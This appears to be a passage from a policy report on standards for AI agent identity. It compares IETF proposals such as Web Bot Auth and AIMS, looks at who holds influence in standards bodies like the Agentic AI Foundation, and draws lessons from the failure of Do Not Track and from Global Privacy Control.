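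The OpenID Foundation's AI identity group told NIST that agents need detailed decisions about what they may do, but the identity systems that would make those decisions are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The group includes people from large technology companies, banks and security vendors, along with independent researchers.

W3C's community groups are good places to test ideas, but their reports are not official W3C standards. The ITU's focus group is at an early stage. It held its first in-person meeting at the end of November 2026 and was still asking governments what they would use agent identity for.

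ISO and IEC approach AI at the level of the organisation. Their standard 42001 sets out how a company should assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and review its own work. A company can pay an outside auditor to certify that it does these things. The certificate could reassure a customer, but a shop can't use it to identify an AI agent at its checkout.

The European bodies are different because their standards can have legal effect. Once the European Commission formally accepts a standard for the AI Act, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. This gives companies a strong reason to follow the standard, although it is formally voluntary. Late standards can also delay the law, because a duty can be hard to enforce before companies know exactly how to comply. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the lack of finished standards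 was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

### Two identity specifications

Two proposals at the IETF show how uneven progress can be, even on one subject in one organisation.

Web Bot Auth lets a website verify which company sent an automated visitor. The company publishes a cryptographic key, and its agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website uses the published key to check the signature, which an impostor cannot forge without the private key. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google were the original draft's main authors. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, and Google runs both agents and services that agents visit.

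The IETF created a working group for Web Bot Auth in 2025, but companies started using the specification while it was still a draft. OpenAI began signing its agent's requests that year. It now asks merchants to recognise these signatures for ChatGPT Wallet, and Visa used the same approach in its Trusted Agent Protocol.

The other proposal, for an "agent identity management system" (AIMS), combines existing standards to cover an agent's identity, credentials, permissions and monitoring. Employees of Defakto Security, Amazon Web Services, Zscaler and Ping Identity, which all sell identity or security services, wrote its first version. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues described the proposal as an individual submission with important security questions unresolved. Anyone may post an individual submission at the IETF. It has no official standing unless a working group adopts it, and it expires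 after six months if nobody updates it.

AIMS is an architecture, so companies can't adopt it the way they adopt a message format. They can use its parts, such as OAuth, which many already use. But the parts alone do not let a seller verify a chain of agents from several companies.

Employees of technology companies wrote both proposals, so authorship alone does not explain why one spread faster. Web Bot Auth is simpler and more useful to its first adopters. Once OpenAI signs its requests, Cloudflare can check them for all the websites it protects, and OpenAI gets fewer refusals. Proving a chain of permission, however, requires every company in the chain to cooperate. Simplicity and commercial interest probably both helped Web Bot Auth, but two cases are too few to separate their effects.

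The successful specification also does less for governance, because a signature identifies the company that operates the agent but not necessarily the user. It also provides no information about an attacker that doesn't sign its requests.

### Does whoever pays set the agenda?

When the Agentic AI Foundation opened, a member of a W3C mailing list wrote that it looked like "a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, and that the fees mostly pay for administrative staff (Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*). Meetings, events and legal work do cost money, but a foundation can raise it without reserving its Technical Committee for the companies that pay the highest fee.

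The membership figures support a precise version of the complaint, which is that members buy influence by taking one of the eight Platinum places. At list prices, the Platinum members together pay at most just under $3 million a year. By February 2026 the foundation had announced at least 36 Gold members, whose fees would come to at least $7.2 million. They shared one board representative, Zhong Wu of Shopify, and had no seats on the Technical Committee. As a group, Gold members pay more than twice as much as Platinum members but have much less influence over which projects the foundation accepts.

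Associate members of the Agentic AI Foundation have the least formal power. According to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), they include two US national laboratories, the US Army and Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public. Associate members pay nothing but have no vote, so Consumer Reports can explain how a payment rule might harm shoppers but can't vote against it.

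Organizations with more money have an advantage even when participation is free. An engineer who earns $200,000 a year and spends one day a week on a specification costs an employer $40,000 a year, plus travel. Amazon can treat this as a normal business expense, but a charity might have to give up another project. The IETF has no membership fee, yet employees of companies with products to sell wrote both of the IETF proposals described above. NIST also accepts comments for free, but somebody has to pay for the time it takes to write dozens of pages.

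Vendors can also organise outside the standards bodies. In September 2026, Okta, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and nine other companies formed the Blueprint Alliance to write a shared design for securing agents. According to Okta's *Industry Leaders Form the Blueprint Alliance to Advance a Shared Architecture* (2026), the design answers four questions: where a company's agents are, what they can do, what they are doing and how to respond. These questions are useful to a customer, but anyone harmed by somebody else's agent would ask whose agent it is and who can stop it.

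This evidence shows who has votes and time and which subjects receive attention, but not that companies have weakened a specification to protect themselves. To test that, researchers would have to compare how often working groups accept proposals from people with and without commercial backing, allowing for the quality of the proposals. Companies also disagree with one another. A security vendor may want stricter rules than an agent developer does, because strict rules help the vendor sell its products.

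A good reason to let companies do much of the work is that people who run large systems know which rules fail in practice. More people learned about the weakness in MCP's connections when Paul Carleton, an Anthropic engineer who helps maintain the protocol, explained it to other developers. An outside committee might have required advance registration, which would be safer but would remove much of what makes MCP useful. Companies are also more likely to adopt a specification if their own engineers have already made it work.

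But implementers know most about the problems they see. In the example of the bank whose agent emailed false payment details, the bank's engineers could say a lot about logs and permissions. The contractor who lost $30,000 could explain that the email had no sign that an agent sent it and no contact for reporting the fraud. A good specification needs both kinds of knowledge, but the contractor is very unlikely to attend a standards meeting.

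Governments or donors could pay people to represent such interests. The EU-funded programme StandICT already gives grants to European experts for standards work. At the salary used above, $400,000 a year would pay for ten people to spend one day a week on agent standards. The money would achieve more if the foundation gave Associates a voting representative on its Technical Committee. Paid representatives may still know less than the companies' engineers, so they would need technical skill as well as independence.

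### Do Not Track

Even a specification that represents everyone's interests can fail if companies lose money by complying with it. Do Not Track was a browser setting that asked websites and advertisers not to follow a user from site to site. When the user switched it on, the browser added one short line to each request. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and other major browsers soon offered it too. W3C also formed a working group in 2011 to define this signal and how companies should respond.

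The group easily settled most of the technical question of how a browser should express the request, but it could not agree on what counted as tracking. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting most of the data, while advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as counting how many people saw an advertisement. Obeying a strict version would have cost advertisers money, and they faced no penalty for ignoring the signal.

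In 2012 Microsoft decided to switch Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that a default setting did not express a user's choice, and the main US advertising alliance said its members could ignore the signal. The objection had some merit, but it also suited advertisers, because a signal that few people sent would cost them little. The alliance left the W3C group in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014. California required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal but still let them ignore it. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

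A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically similar, but California law gives companies a reason to obey it. Companies covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as a valid request not to sell or share the user's personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's allegations that it had ignored such requests, among other violations.

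How people respond to signals for agents will depend on who benefits. Reading an agent's ID helps a shop avoid fraud, so a good specification may be enough to get shops to use it. A sign telling agents to stay off a website is more likely to be ignored, as Do Not Track was, because an agent that obeys may fail to finish its user's task. United Airlines can enforce such a rule by blocking agents it recognises, but a small website may be unable to tell agents from people.

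If victims had a standard way to ask an operator to stop an agent, OpenAI or Google would probably answer quickly to protect its reputation. An operator with no reputation to protect could ignore the request, unless a law or its cloud provider's terms required a reply. It would still make sense to write the specification first, so that the law or contract could define exactly which requests the operator has to answer.
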